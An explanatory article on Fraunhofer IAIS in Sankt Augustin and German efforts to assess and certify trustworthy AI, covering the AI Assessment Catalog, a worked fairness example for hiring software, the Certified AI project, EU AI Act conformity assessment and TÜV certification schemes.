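# Fraunhofer IAIS in Sankt Augustin and German work on certifying trustworthy AI

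## The institutes in Sankt Augustin and why they took up certification

The Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (Fraunhofer IAIS) is a German research institute for applied artificial intelligence. It is based at Schloss Birlinghoven, a castle and research campus in Sankt Augustin, near Bonn in the state of North Rhine-Westphalia. Since 2019 its researchers have worked on turning the general demand for trustworthy AI into criteria that an assessor can check on a particular piece of software. They have published the AI Assessment Catalog, a free guide for examining AI applications, and led Certified AI, a state-funded project intended to move from the catalog to certificates. The institute also co-led the consortium that built Teuken-7B, a language model for European languages.

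### Fraunhofer IAIS

The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, the parent organisation, does applied research for companies and public bodies. Federal and state governments cover at most a third of its contract research budget, according to Fraunhofer, and the institutes have to compete for the rest through private contracts and public project grants. Companies paid 966 million euros in 2025, roughly 30 percent of the budget, which Fraunhofer IESE, a sister institute, puts at 3.2 billion euros.

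IAIS has about 350 employees, with further sites in Dresden and Heilbronn, and works for customers in finance, law, healthcare, manufacturing, media, retail and government, according to its profile (Fraunhofer IAIS, 2026). Its director is Stefan Wrobel, a computer scientist who also holds a chair at the University of Bonn, and his deputy is Dirk Hecker. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Organization* page lists six research departments, one of which, AI Assurance and Assessments, works on testing. Its head, Maximilian Poretschkin, is a physicist by training and has been involved in the certification effort from the start.

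In Fraunhofer IAIS's *Offerings for AI assurance & AI assessments*, the department advertises help at every stage, from working out which laws and standards apply to a customer's system to recommending technical safeguards, writing test requirements for particular industries and carrying out tests. For one international technology corporation, it is developing software that searches language models' training texts for bias against protected groups and reduces what it finds. The same team can advise a company on safeguards and later test them, which raises a concern about its independence. The concern would be more serious if the department issued certificates, but after a test it offers a scientific evaluation report instead.

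*Assessing AI Trustworthiness*, a set of lecture slides (Wrobel 2022), describes CertAI, a service that the reinsurer Munich Re was then building to examine finished AI systems. Customers would get a detailed report and a quality seal. IAIS supplied the method and helped with the technical tests, while the seal carried Munich Re's brand.

### The institutions around it

Fraunhofer SCAI, the Institute for Algorithms and Scientific Computing, shares the Birlinghoven campus. It develops mathematical methods and software for simulation, optimisation and data analysis. SCAI and IAIS make up the Sankt Augustin centre of Fraunhofer's quantum computing network, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Our research network*. There they study machine learning on quantum computers, which calculate with quantum states instead of ordinary bits. This research has no stated connection with certification.

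Hochschule Bonn-Rhein-Sieg, a university of applied sciences with a campus in the town, is a more academic partner. With the University of Bonn, RWTH Aachen University and the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, it supports b-it, a centre for computer science research and teaching that Wrobel leads. Wrobel also names the Hochschule as a partner in research on "hybrid AI", which combines learning from data with knowledge that people have written down. The Hochschule has its own project due to start in 2027. Voss reports in *Sankt Augustin*, an article for the newspaper Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger, that it will use AI to study how electricity, gas, hydrogen and communication networks can withstand extreme weather and cyberattacks. The project is about protecting infrastructure with AI. Whether the AI itself can be trusted is a separate question, which should be answered before the AI is used on a gas network.

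The Lamarr Institute for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence is one of Germany's national AI centres and counts trustworthy and secure AI among its aims. Four partners run it: IAIS, the logistics institute Fraunhofer IML, TU Dortmund University and the University of Bonn. The federal government and North Rhine-Westphalia fund it permanently, according to a job advertisement from Fraunhofer IAIS. Such funding is unusual for this group of institutions, most of whose work depends on temporary grants and contracts.

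KI.NRW put certification on the agenda. The state government of North Rhine-Westphalia set it up at the end of 2018 to bring together its AI activities, and IAIS runs its office. Its tasks are to move research into companies, especially small and medium-sized ones, to train workers and to encourage public debate about AI. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Kompetenzplattform KI.NRW entwickelt mit Beteiligung des BSI einen Prüfkatalog zur Zertifizierung* (2019), a press release from May of that year, already listed a seal of quality for trustworthy AI among the platform's central aims. In it, the state's economics minister, Andreas Pinkwart, presented certification as a way to secure the brand "KI Made in Germany". The motive was therefore partly commercial from the beginning, as the state hoped a credible label would help it sell AI, and IAIS had the expertise to develop one.

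### What ordinary testing misses

The technical motive is that learned models are hard to test. In a conventional program, a programmer writes the rules, so a tester can check each small unit and combine the results into a judgement on the whole. Poretschkin explains why this does not work for a neural network in *How can the trustworthiness and transparency of AI systems be guaranteed?*, an article for the Lamarr Institute's blog. Training adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Usually nobody can split the result into parts that each do a separately checkable job, so the tester has to examine the network as a whole.

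Poretschkin points out that a network working in an open environment can receive a practically unlimited range of inputs, so it is very hard to say how much of that range a given set of tests covers. For certain network designs and precisely specified inputs, one can instead prove mathematically that the outputs stay within limits. This was not yet practical for many applications when he wrote, before the EU had adopted its AI Act.

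A test result can also go out of date. Some models keep learning while in use, and others may behave differently once their inputs no longer resemble the training data. *Trustworthy Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Cremers, Englander et al., 2019), the white paper that opened the certification effort, gives the example of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up racist phrases from its users within a day. The paper calls the controlled use of systems that learn in operation an unsolved problem and recommends continuous human monitoring as the best safeguard available.

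Their other examples concern models that had seemed to work. An image classifier recognised horses by a watermark in the pictures and ignored the animal's shape. A traffic sign recogniser failed when someone put inconspicuous stickers on the signs. Developers usually test such models on separate data with the same statistical distribution as the training data. But if the test pictures carry the same watermark, the horse classifier will pass.

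Wrobel's slides add a case in which an accurate model ran into trouble in deployment. Google built a system that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal images with an accuracy above 90 percent, about the level of human experts. Thai clinics then used it for screening, and researchers who followed 11 of them over eight months found problems that no test of the model on clean images would have predicted. The system rejected more than 20 percent of the images because of poor scan quality, so staff had to retake them or care for the patients in some other way. Cloud processing also caused long delays.

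IAIS therefore wants to examine more than the model. It uses the term "AI application" to mean the mapping from inputs to outputs that a machine-learning model and the software around it perform in a given use. That software has to detect when the model fails and work around the failure. The same pedestrian detector may be acceptable in one product and dangerous in another, so the first step in any examination is to settle where the application begins and ends.

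### The 2019 white paper

Thirteen people wrote the white paper: computer scientists from IAIS, philosophers from the University of Bonn and a legal scholar from the University of Cologne. Wrobel, the philosopher Markus Gabriel and the lawyer Frauke Rostalski signed the foreword. An expert group of the European Commission had published ethics guidelines for AI in April 2019. Cremers and colleagues built on these guidelines but found them too general to use for certification. They proposed six "audit areas": fairness, transparency, autonomy and control, data protection, security, and reliability. As far as possible, a specialist in each area should be able to judge that area alone.

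The philosophers limited the role of ethics to supplying guidelines for the use of existing technology, within the framework of human rights. They set aside whether machines could have rights or count as moral agents, because certifying a specific application does not require an answer. They also rejected programming a moral system into the software, arguing that ethics changes over time and that people do not agree on which system is correct.

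The white paper resolves conflicts between the areas by applying the principle of proportionality, a standard tool of German constitutional law for weighing competing interests. For example, a company may want to keep its model secret while the people the model affects want to know how it works. Under the white paper's approach, applications that affect other people's rights must in general be transparent, and exceptions are possible only where the weighing justifies them. The white paper also covers the case where lawyers demand something no engineer can deliver, such as unlimited transparency. The question then is whether the application is permissible at all.

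To assess the fairness of software that ranks job applicants, an assessor following the white paper would first name the groups that the software must not disadvantage, then choose a definition of fairness and express it as a number. Group fairness requires comparable results across groups, such as a similar rate of correct selections among men and women. Individual fairness requires that the software treat two equivalent applicants the same. The white paper does not prescribe either definition or set a threshold at which a difference between groups becomes too large. That is defensible for a document meant to cover every kind of AI, but it left the hardest part of the work to the catalog.

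To award the certificate, accredited inspectors would check technical reliability and responsible use from an ethical and legal point of view. In Fraunhofer IAIS's press release on the *White paper*, Wrobel also hoped that certification would promote fair competition between suppliers. The plan was to publish a first version of the catalog at the beginning of 2020 and then start certifying, with restrictions for systems that learn in operation and for critical security applications.

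### The agreement with the BSI

The institute had an early government partner in the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Germany's cybersecurity authority, which joined IAIS in announcing the catalog in May 2019. The BSI has long experience in designing and recognising test standards for information technology. Security was also the audit area with the most existing material to borrow from. Cremers and colleagues noted that it had many checkable standards, though none dealt with the peculiarities of AI.

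On 24 November 2020, Wrobel and the BSI's president, Arne Schönbohm, signed a cooperation agreement. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Künstliche Intelligenz sicher und vertrauenswürdig gestalten* (2020), the two sides would develop test procedures that could serve as a basis for technical standards. Certified AI was to be the first large project under the agreement, starting in early 2021. Companies would help define what they needed and take part in pilot tests.

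By then the original schedule had slipped. Wrobel was promising the first tests with companies for the following year, with certification to come sometime after that. In 2019 the plan had been to move more or less directly from the catalog to certificates. The 2020 agreement added standards as a step between the two, which seems sounder, because a certificate means little unless the issuer can point to a published standard that the system meets.

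### Assessment, certification and conformity assessment

People in the German debate often use "testing" and "certification" almost interchangeably, and a legal procedure with a similar name has added to the confusion since the EU passed its AI Act. Software that ranks job applicants is a good example for showing the differences.

An **assessment** is a structured examination of an AI application against stated criteria. Either the vendor of the ranking software or an outsider can carry it out. Poretschkin distinguishes tests of the process from tests of the product. Testing the process means asking how the vendor chose its training data and who responds to complaints, while testing the product means running applications through the software and comparing the rankings. Both kinds of test can lead to a report with favorable findings, unfavorable findings or both.

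**Certification** is a formal statement by an independent body that a system it has assessed meets a published standard or scheme. An employer who buys certified software for ranking job applicants knows that someone other than the vendor has checked it against that standard. If the standard covers only data security, the certificate is not evidence that the rankings are fair.

A **conformity assessment** is the procedure by which a provider shows that a high-risk system meets the requirements of the EU AI Act. The Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. Wrobel's slides, made during the negotiations over the draft, give an example for each level, and the final law kept the basic scheme. The Act prohibits some practices, such as certain forms of social scoring. It sets strict rules for high-risk systems, such as software for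 selecting job candidates. Chatbots are subject to transparency rules so that people know they are dealing with a machine. Spam filters face no special requirements.

The provider of such a system must manage its risks throughout its life, control the quality of the data, write technical documentation and make sure the system keeps logs. The provider must also give users adequate information, allow for human oversight and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Articles 9 to 15 of the Act set out these duties. After the conformity assessment, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and, for most kinds of high-risk system, including hiring software, registers the system in an EU database.

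Some conformity assessments must involve an outside body, but Article 43 of the Act lets providers of hiring software carry out theirs alone, through internal controls. The vendor of the ranking software could therefore meet its legal duty without any outsider examining the product. If it commissioned a thorough assessment from IAIS or bought a seal from a private scheme, it would still have to complete the legal procedure.

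## How the AI Assessment Catalog judges an AI application

The ranking software's vendor or an outsider could assess it with the AI Assessment Catalog, the guide that the 2019 white paper had promised. IAIS published the catalog in German in July 2021. The English translation, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), is addressed to developers who want to make an AI application trustworthy and to assessors who have to examine one. It runs to about 160 pages. North Rhine-Westphalia's economics ministry supported the work, according to the institute's web page *AI Assessment Catalog*. By December 2026 the catalog had more than 7,000 downloads, according to *KI-Qualität made in NRW* (2026), Fraunhofer IAIS's press release for a new edition. The steps and examples below come from the first edition.

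### What the assessor examines

Poretschkin and colleagues distinguish four things people can mean when they talk about testing "the AI". The **model** is the mathematical object that training produces, such as a neural network's architecture and learned parameters. The **AI component** is the model plus the steps that prepare its inputs and convert its outputs. In software that ranks job applications, those steps might turn a CV into a list of numbers and the model's raw output into a score. The **embedding** is the conventional software around the component, such as the upload form, a check for unreadable files and the screen on which a recruiter sees the ranking. Together these parts perform the **AI application**, which in this example is mapping job applications to a ranking.

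If the AI application is part of a larger product, someone has to decide which components belong to it. For a pedestrian detector in a self-driving car, the application includes the software that checks the detector's outputs for consistency, but not the route planner.

The catalog covers risks that machine learning creates or makes considerably worse. An assessor would use existing standards for code quality or hardware security.

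### The six dimensions

The catalog renames the white paper's audit areas as six dimensions of trustworthiness. Each dimension contains several risk areas, each of which groups related risks that similar measures can reduce.

| Dimension | Question for the assessor | Some of its risk areas |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Does the application put people at an unjustified disadvantage? | Unfair behavior learned during development |
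| Autonomy and control | Do humans and software share the work appropriately, and do people keep enough freedom to act? | Task distribution; informing users and affected people |
| Transparency | Can users and experts understand how it works, and can someone reproduce and justify its results? | Explanations for users; explanations for experts; auditability |
| Reliability | Does the AI component give correct and stable outputs, with a realistic estimate of its own uncertainty? | Performance on regular inputs; robustness; intercepting errors; uncertainty estimation |
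| Safety and security | Does the application avoid accidents and withstand attacks? | Functional safety; integrity and availability |
| Data protection | Does it protect personal data and trade secrets? | Personal data; business-relevant information |

The division into risk areas is useful because different risks need different remedies. A badly scanned CV and a holiday photo uploaded by mistake both threaten the reliability of CV-ranking software. The software should still rank the scanned CV correctly, which is a matter of robustness. It should recognise that it cannot rank the photo and reject it, which falls under intercepting errors.

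Every dimension except autonomy and control also has a risk area called "control of dynamics". It covers changes after the assessment, either in the outside world (concept drift) or in a model that keeps learning (model drift).

### From risks to criteria

The vendor starts by writing a short profile of the AI application that describes its task, its inputs and outputs, its main components, the role of humans and the uses for which it is unsuitable.

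The next step is to rate the protection requirement for each dimension as low, medium or high, based on the damage a failure there could cause. Poretschkin and colleagues took this step from IT-Grundschutz, the BSI's method for baseline IT security. For fairness, they rate visa decisions, university admissions and automated lending high, for example, speech recognition medium and the prediction of machine failures low. Software that ranks job applicants would probably rate high, since it influences who gets a chance at a job. Suppose the vendor rates the software's protection requirement for reliability as medium.

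The assessor can skip any dimension rated low. This saves a lot of work, but if the rating is wrong, the assessment misses every problem in that dimension. The catalog gives personalised advertising recommendations as an example of low fairness requirements, which seems doubtful if the advertisements are for jobs.

The catalog does not allow a low rating for reliability, because that would mean a malfunction could cause at most negligible damage, even to the operator's earnings or reputation. The quality of such an application would not matter, and in the extreme case a program with random outputs could replace it. An application must also work to some minimum degree before an assessor can judge the other dimensions meaningfully. For example, a random ranking would treat men and women equally on average but would be useless.

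For each dimension rated medium or high, the vendor then analyses the risks in every risk area. In the fairness area, it begins with the characteristics in Germany's General Equal Treatment Act, such as gender, ethnic origin, age, religion and disability, and adds any other groups the software might treat unfairly. It must also document which differences in treatment are acceptable. The catalog's example is car insurance, where a customer's age may justify a different premium but gender should not. For the ranking software, the vendor might accept differences due to relevant work experience but not to gender. Its **objective** would be that women do not miss the shortlist because of their gender.

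To check impartially whether the software meets an objective, an assessor needs a **criterion**, preferably a numerical one. The catalog sets no universal thresholds, and Poretschkin and colleagues explain why with an example from Germany's standardization roadmap for AI. The BLEU score compares a machine translation with a human one and ranges from 0 to 100, where 100 is a perfect match. The example recommends a score of at least 35 for translating social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters. A single threshold for all translation software would be too lax for medical letters or needlessly strict for social media posts, and BLEU doesn't apply to a pedestrian detector. The catalog therefore lists accepted metrics and leaves the developer to choose one, set a target interval and justify both.

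The list has 19 definitions of fairness. **Demographic parity** requires the software to shortlist the same share of men as of women, while **equal opportunity** requires this only among suitable applicants. Suppose the vendor chooses demographic parity because the training data record past decisions by human recruiters, which may have been unfair to women. It allows a gap of at most 5 percentage points. For reliability, it requires the software to agree with the recruiters on at least 90 percent of applicants.

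### From measures to a verdict

All figures in this example are invented. The vendor tests the software on 1,000 past applications that the model has not seen, 500 from men and 500 from women. The recruiters had invited 150 of the men and 50 of the women. The software also shortlists 150 men and 50 women, though not exactly the same people. Its selection rates are therefore 30 percent for men and 10 percent for women. The gap of 20 percentage points is four times what the vendor allowed, so the software fails.

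The vendor now needs **measures**, which the catalog sorts by where they take effect:

- **Data:** The vendor can check the training data for bias and correct it before training.
- **AI component:** It can change the loss function, the quantity that training minimises, so that unfair results count as errors. It can also adjust the model's outputs afterwards.
- **Embedding:** It can check that the surrounding software does not bring the unfairness back, for example through a filter that rejects CVs with career breaks.
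- **Operation:** It can monitor the selection rates once employers use the product.

A developer does not have to take every measure in the catalog and can add others. The measures taken must together reduce the relevant risks to an acceptable level. Depending on the measure, the developer supplies documentation, a test report, a description of a process or some combination of these.

In this case the vendor reweights the training data so that rare examples, such as women the recruiters invited, count for more. The vendor then retrains the model and repeats the test.

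| Invented test results | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Men shortlisted, of 500 | 150 (30%) | 110 (22%) |
| Women shortlisted, of 500 | 50 (10%) | 90 (18%) |
| Gap in selection rates | 20 points | 4 points |
| Shortlisted among the 150 men the recruiters invited | 120 (80%) | 100 (67%) |
| Shortlisted among the 50 women the recruiters invited | 40 (80%) | 45 (90%) |
| Agreement with the recruiters on all 1,000 applicants | 92% | 89% |

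The **overall assessment** of a risk area compares the results with the criteria. The software now meets its fairness criterion, but its agreement with the recruiters has dropped to one point below the reliability target. The assessor records the shortfall, which does not automatically mean failure. Before the product goes on sale, a sound monitoring plan can be enough for a positive result on the control of dynamics. A later assessor should also check that the monitoring takes place and works.

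The summary of each dimension lists the gaps found in its risk areas and assesses the remaining risk against the protection requirement. A single gap is less serious when that requirement is rated medium than when it is rated high.

Finally, the assessor weighs the dimensions against each other. Poretschkin and colleagues anticipated the conflict in this example, noting that improving a fairness metric can reduce accuracy if the test data are themselves unfair by that metric. They allow a gap to remain if it is within reasonable limits and the developer can plausibly show that a trade-off makes it unavoidable. The vendor could argue that fairness has the higher protection requirement and that the recruiters' decisions are a poor standard for judging accuracy anyway. Some of the new errors, as measured against those decisions, may be women whom the recruiters should have invited. An assessor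 could ask whether a different measure would have met both targets, and the vendor should be able to show that it tried to find one.

The catalog's term for the whole documented case, from the measures and test results up to this final judgement, is the **safeguarding argumentation**.

### How much the choice of criterion matters

The catalog's list of fairness definitions includes both the one the vendor chose and equal opportunity. If the vendor had chosen equal opportunity and used the recruiters' invitations as the measure of suitability, the original software would have passed, because it shortlisted 80 percent of the invited men and 80 percent of the invited women. After retraining, it shortlists 67 percent of the invited men and 90 percent of the invited women, so it would fail.

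The freedom to choose criteria lets one guide serve for translation, pedestrian detection and hiring. But two competent assessors can reach opposite verdicts on the same product, and an employer comparing two vendors' reports may be comparing different tests. The duty to justify each choice reduces this problem. A good assessor would object to using equal opportunity as the metric here, since it treats the recruiters' decisions as correct when those decisions are what is in doubt. A vendor assessing its own product has little reason to raise that objection. The flexibility seems worth these drawbacks for a developer's internal use, but for certification someone would first have to fix the criteria for each type of application.

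The BSI's AIC4, a 2021 catalog for auditing cloud-based AI services, has criteria for robustness, performance, reliability, data quality, explainability and bias. Poretschkin and colleagues object that it neither specifies the requirements for these risks nor explains how to check them in a particular system. Their own catalog shows how to get from a risk to a checkable criterion, although the developer still supplies the final number.

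### A trial on an art installation

In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025), Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, three researchers in Graz, Austria, tried the catalog on an existing system. They chose RIOT, an installation by the artist Karen Palmer in which the plot of a film changes with the viewer's facial expression. A webcam photographs the viewer, and EmoPy, an open-source program, classifies the face as showing anger, fear, calm or surprise. Emotion recognition can count as high-risk under the AI Act, and EmoPy's code was public and fairly well documented. But its developers had moved on to other work, and although the lead developer answered questions, the researchers still had to assume which of EmoPy's models the installation used.

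They rated the protection requirement medium for fairness, autonomy and control, reliability, and data protection, and low for transparency and for safety and security. They examined two of the four medium dimensions. On reliability, they found that the system worked well enough for its purpose and would be certifiable with better testing and documentation. On fairness, they judged it not certifiable without significant improvements, because nobody had defined the groups to protect or a metric for comparing them. In *AI Certification and Assessment Catalogues*, a shorter workshop paper on the same trial, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) add that they therefore calculated no fairness metrics, so the trial did not establish whether the system treated groups unequally.

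Autischer and colleagues praised the catalog for being thorough and for clearly separating the model, the application and the surrounding code. They also found it slow to work through, with near-duplicate questions, data questions scattered over many subsections, and little guidance on how to answer. Their most serious complaint was that it concentrates on documents and never directly addresses the code. This can suit a company that wants to keep its code secret, but an assessor who reads only documents depends on what the developer chose to measure.

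The catalog partly addresses this complaint by allowing an assessor to run independent tests instead of relying on the developer's results. Poretschkin and colleagues state that this gives the assessment a higher level of assurance. Several of the fairness measures also call for test reports. Autischer and colleagues could have labelled a set of faces by gender and compared the error rates. Independent testing is optional, though, so the complaint still applies to any assessment that omits it.

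In their follow-up, *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) show how much such tests can add. They rebuilt the emotion recognition software so that they could test and change it. The rebuilt version classified 53.88 percent of the validation images correctly, which had looked acceptable on paper. Tests then showed that its average confidence in its answers was about 27 percent, close to the 25 percent that an even split among four emotions would give. They also used software to estimate the gender, race and age of the people in the training images and found mostly white and middle-aged faces.

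The researchers added images, labelled them by demographic group and trained a larger network. Accuracy rose to 68.19 percent, above their minimum of 60 percent, and confidence rose to 78.7 percent. The accuracy figures before and after these changes come from different sets of images, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The researchers then applied the catalog again and concluded that the system passed on both reliability and fairness.

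The pass on fairness depended heavily on the judgement of Autischer and colleagues. Accuracy was 69.78 percent for women and 66.22 percent for men. It was nearly 70 percent for white people and 62 percent for African Americans, a gap the team considered acceptable without naming a limit. For people aged 70 and over it was 45.61 percent. The team accepted this because it could not find more training images and older people were not the installation's main audience, but it would require a fix for other uses.

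If the confidence figure is an average over all the test images, the model is also overconfident by about ten points, because its average confidence should match its accuracy of 68 percent. The catalog covers this problem in its risk area on uncertainty estimation.

The catalog was clearly useful to these researchers as a development tool, because working through it helped them find missing data and a weak model. The trials are much weaker evidence that its verdicts can be trusted, because in the follow-up the same people built the system, chose the limits and decided that it had passed. Autischer and colleagues acknowledge that an independent assessment would add validation. They also state that completing the catalog does not show compliance with the AI Act.

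### Several AI components and the new edition

The first edition assumes that an AI application contains a single AI component. An ensemble, which combines several models for one task, counts as one model. If an application has several distinct components, an assessor can examine each separately, but the catalog does not address how they interact. For example, one model might summarise CVs and another score the summaries. The first might omit slightly more relevant experience for some groups, and the second might give short summaries lower scores. Each model could pass its own assessment even if the two together treated those groups unfairly.

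This limit matters more now that companies build systems that plan and act by themselves, often using several models and tools. In Fraunhofer IAIS's press release of 7 December 2026, Poretschkin calls such systems a new challenge for assessors and describes the results so far as a starting point for meeting it.

The main change announced for the new edition is that it explains in detail how the dimensions and criteria relate to the requirements of the AI Act. The new edition also draws on experience from practical trials. The first edition could refer only to the European Commission's draft of April 2021. Poretschkin and colleagues compared their catalog with the draft's list of required technical documentation and found that the catalog covered four of the points and part of a fifth. With the new mapping, the vendor of the ranking software should be able to see which legal requirement each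 test result supports.

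## From assessment to certification: the Certified AI project and the AI Act

A company that works through the catalog ends up with a detailed report, but a buyer cannot easily tell from it how strict the examination was. A useful certificate also needs an agreed standard, tests that another assessor could repeat, an independent body whose competence someone has checked, and enough legal or commercial value to justify the expense. The white paper *Welche Zertifizierung ist hilfreich für Verbraucher\*innen* (Baeva, Brunner and colleagues, 2023), which came out of workshops Poretschkin co-led, calls for minimum standards, validated test tools and accredited examiners. It warns that a company assessing its own product can set low thresholds or select the criteria it expects to meet.

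Certified AI, which IAIS and the BSI had announced in 2020, was supposed to supply much of what was missing. It started in March 2021 with money from North Rhine-Westphalia's economics ministry. It was due to end in February 2026 but ran until December, according to *Certified AI*, a project page from DIN, the German standards organisation. IAIS coordinated the work. The University of Bonn contributed computer scientists and philosophers, the University of Cologne legal scholars, and RWTH Aachen University researchers in business and economics. DIN was a full partner. The BSI was an associated partner, and about 25 other organisations, from fields such as telecommunications, finance and chemicals, were also associated with the project.

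### An agreed standard

The catalog cannot serve as this standard by itself because it leaves metrics and thresholds to the developer. According to Fraunhofer IAIS, the partners in Certified AI developed the six dimensions into more concrete criteria and worked out a uniform way to specify what an assessor is examining. DIN organised "user circles" in which companies and other interested parties discussed the results and checked them against example uses. DIN describes bringing the results into European and international standards as an aim.

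The most important standards for high-risk systems are the harmonised standards that the European organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing for the AI Act. If a provider follows one, authorities assume that its system meets the matching legal requirements unless there is evidence to the contrary. This presumption of conformity applies only once the EU has listed the standard in its Official Journal. In July 2026, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) still described these standards as work to come. The first draft to reach public comment, in October 2025, was prEN 18286, on providers' quality management. A standard of that kind covers how a company organises its work and does not set accuracy requirements for its software.

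CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*, a technical report on conformity assessment, examines how far AI makes it harder to assess things like data quality and software engineering. It can guide assessors, but following it does not create a presumption of conformity.

MISSION KI, a national initiative, dealt with systems for which the AI Act has few rules. The federal digital ministry and acatech, the national academy of engineering, commissioned it in 2023, according to *Newly founded MISSION KI initiative develops seal of approval for artificial intelligence* (2023), by the technology association VDE. IAIS joined VDE, the TÜV AI.Lab, the consultancy PwC Germany and others to develop a quality standard and a voluntary seal. The seal was meant to set minimum requirements for applications that otherwise had at most a transparency duty. The digital minister, Volker Wissing, hoped it would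 make "AI made in Germany" a competitive advantage, much as Pinkwart had hoped for North Rhine-Westphalia's label in 2019.

### Tests that another assessor can repeat

The Certified AI consortium built a test platform and prototype tools for examining models and data, and tried them with companies from several industries. In Fraunhofer IAIS's *Lösungen für leistungsfähige und vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz* (2024), Poretschkin describes the method behind the tools. The tester specifies exactly where the system will be used, describes the possible inputs by meaningful properties, and looks for errors. Fraunhofer's *Use Cases for Trustworthy AI* gives the example of a factory model that recognises one kind of defect only in certain scenarios.

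Fabian Malms, who managed the project at IAIS, said at its close that the partners had shown the trustworthiness of AI on real systems in real companies. This claim would be easier to judge with a published list of the systems, criteria and results. The project did produce guidance with industry, such as *Trustworthy AI Operations* (Fink, Helmer and colleagues, 2026), a white paper with a co-author from BITMARCK, an IT company for health insurers.

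IAIS researchers explain a search for weaknesses in much more detail in a paper on image recognition, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*. The money came from safe.trAIn, a project on driverless trains, so the paper is not a result of Certified AI, but it follows the approach that Poretschkin describes. The search has four steps:

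1. Experts list the properties that matter for safety or fairness. For pedestrians, these include age, gender, clothing colour and how much of the person is hidden.
2. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, labels every test image with these properties. Labelling a large dataset by hand would usually cost too much.
3. The model under test processes every image, and the tester records a 0 for each correct answer and a 1 for each error. The error rate of a subset is the average of these numbers.
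4. A search program called SliceLine goes through the subsets that share one property or a combination of two, such as women wearing hats. It ranks them by error rate and size. In most of the experiments, a subset counted as weak if its error rate was at least 1.5 times the overall rate.

Without the properties, a tester could put all misclassified images into one subset with an error rate of 100 percent, but a developer would learn nothing from it about what to fix.

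CLIP also makes mistakes, and these can hide a weakness. Let *p* be the share of images labelled "hat" that really show one. Then:

observed error = *p* × (error with hats) + (1 − *p*) × (error without hats)

Suppose *p* is 50 percent, and the model fails on 60 percent of the images with hats and 4 percent of the others. The observed error for images labelled "hat" is then 32 percent. The images labelled "no hat" provide a second equation of the same kind, and the tester can solve the two for the true error rates. To estimate how reliable the labels are, people check a sample of 60 images for each attribute. The calculation assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to CLIP's, but Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this was not always true.

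They tried the method on a publicly available image classifier and CelebA, a collection of 202,599 pictures of celebrities' faces. The classifier had to recognise that each picture showed a person, and was right 94.44 percent of the time. But all seven of the worst subsets the search found involved hats. The classifier failed on 69 percent of the 2,947 pictures labelled in CelebA's own annotations as women wearing hats. These pictures make up about 1.5 percent of the collection but account for roughly 18 percent of the errors. The classifier probably treated the hat as the main object, since its output was often "artifact".

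With CLIP's labels alone, the error for women with hats appeared to be 38 percent, and the correction raised the estimate to 61 percent. The correction can also overestimate the error. For people with hats and no beard, it gave 69 percent when the true figure was 51. The researchers consider an overestimate the safer mistake, which is reasonable when the purpose is to find problems but less reasonable if a certificate is refused without checking the estimate.

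The researchers then tested pedestrian detection. One model missed about 6 percent of pedestrians on average but an estimated 22 percent in its worst subset, which contained 14 percent of all pedestrians. For another, the figures were 1.5 percent on average and 10 percent in a subset with 9 percent of the pedestrians. The weak subsets of both models repeatedly involved skin colour, clothing colour and partly hidden bodies. A third model, for railway scenes, seemed to have a weakness related to age, but this finding is less certain because CLIP's label "young" was correct for only 42 percent of the railway images in the sample.

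The search can find a weakness only if someone has listed the relevant property and the test images include enough examples of it. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) describes an independent experiment in which researchers varied one property of a traffic scene at a time. Their pedestrian detector was already inconsistent at detecting adults, and it systematically failed to detect children. A tester who left age off the list would miss such a failure. A standard would have to specify the properties, the test data and the cut-off to make the search repeatable.

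### An accredited, independent body

There is no sign that anyone issued a certificate under Certified AI. The partners presented their results in Bonn on 7 December 2026, including the criteria, the platform, the prototype tools and studies of the legal, ethical and economic questions. IAIS published the new edition of the catalog and a white paper on conformity assessment from the companies' point of view. Fraunhofer IAIS calls these results the basis for test laboratories, which are still only planned, where companies could develop, test and certify their systems. This is a modest result for a project that ran for almost six years and was meant to lead to certification, though the tools and criteria may be useful to whoever does certify.

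Certification bodies also need oversight, which in Germany comes from the national accreditation body, DAkkS. Baeva and colleagues argue that accreditation matters for voluntary certificates too, because consumers usually know the organisation behind a seal but not the individual examiner.

The TÜV organisations, which many Germans know from compulsory car inspections, are the closest to offering AI certificates on a large scale. Their joint programme will go into regular operation in 2027, according to *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*, a November 2026 press release from their association, TÜV-Verband. In *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*, an article for the technology site mobiFlip, Hesse (2026) describes three examinations that the TÜV AI.Lab developed. Companies can choose each one separately.

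| Examination | What the examiners do |
|---|---|
| AI Core Check | Check basic quality and safety requirements for systems outside the high-risk category |
| AI Risk Coverage | Assess the risks of a particular use, and check through documents and site visits how the provider limits them |
| AI Assurance | Also test selected properties of the system, such as its robustness to unexpected inputs |

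Three organisations took part in the pilots: the software company Phnx Alpha, the care-sector company CoPilot Pflege and the police of Baden-Württemberg. The TÜV organisations have finished the pilot phase and intend to use the experience in the final criteria.

AI Core Check covers mostly the same topics as the MISSION KI standard, while the other two examine the risks of a specific use in more depth. As Hesse describes them, only AI Assurance adds tests of the system's behaviour. A buyer who notices the TÜV name but not the type of examination could easily assume that the examiners checked more than they did.

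Austria is ahead of this schedule. TRUSTIFAI was already offering certification under its own scheme in September 2026, according to a company press release (APA-OTS, *Vertrauenswürdige KI*, 2026). It is a joint venture of TÜV Austria, Johannes Kepler University Linz and a software research centre.

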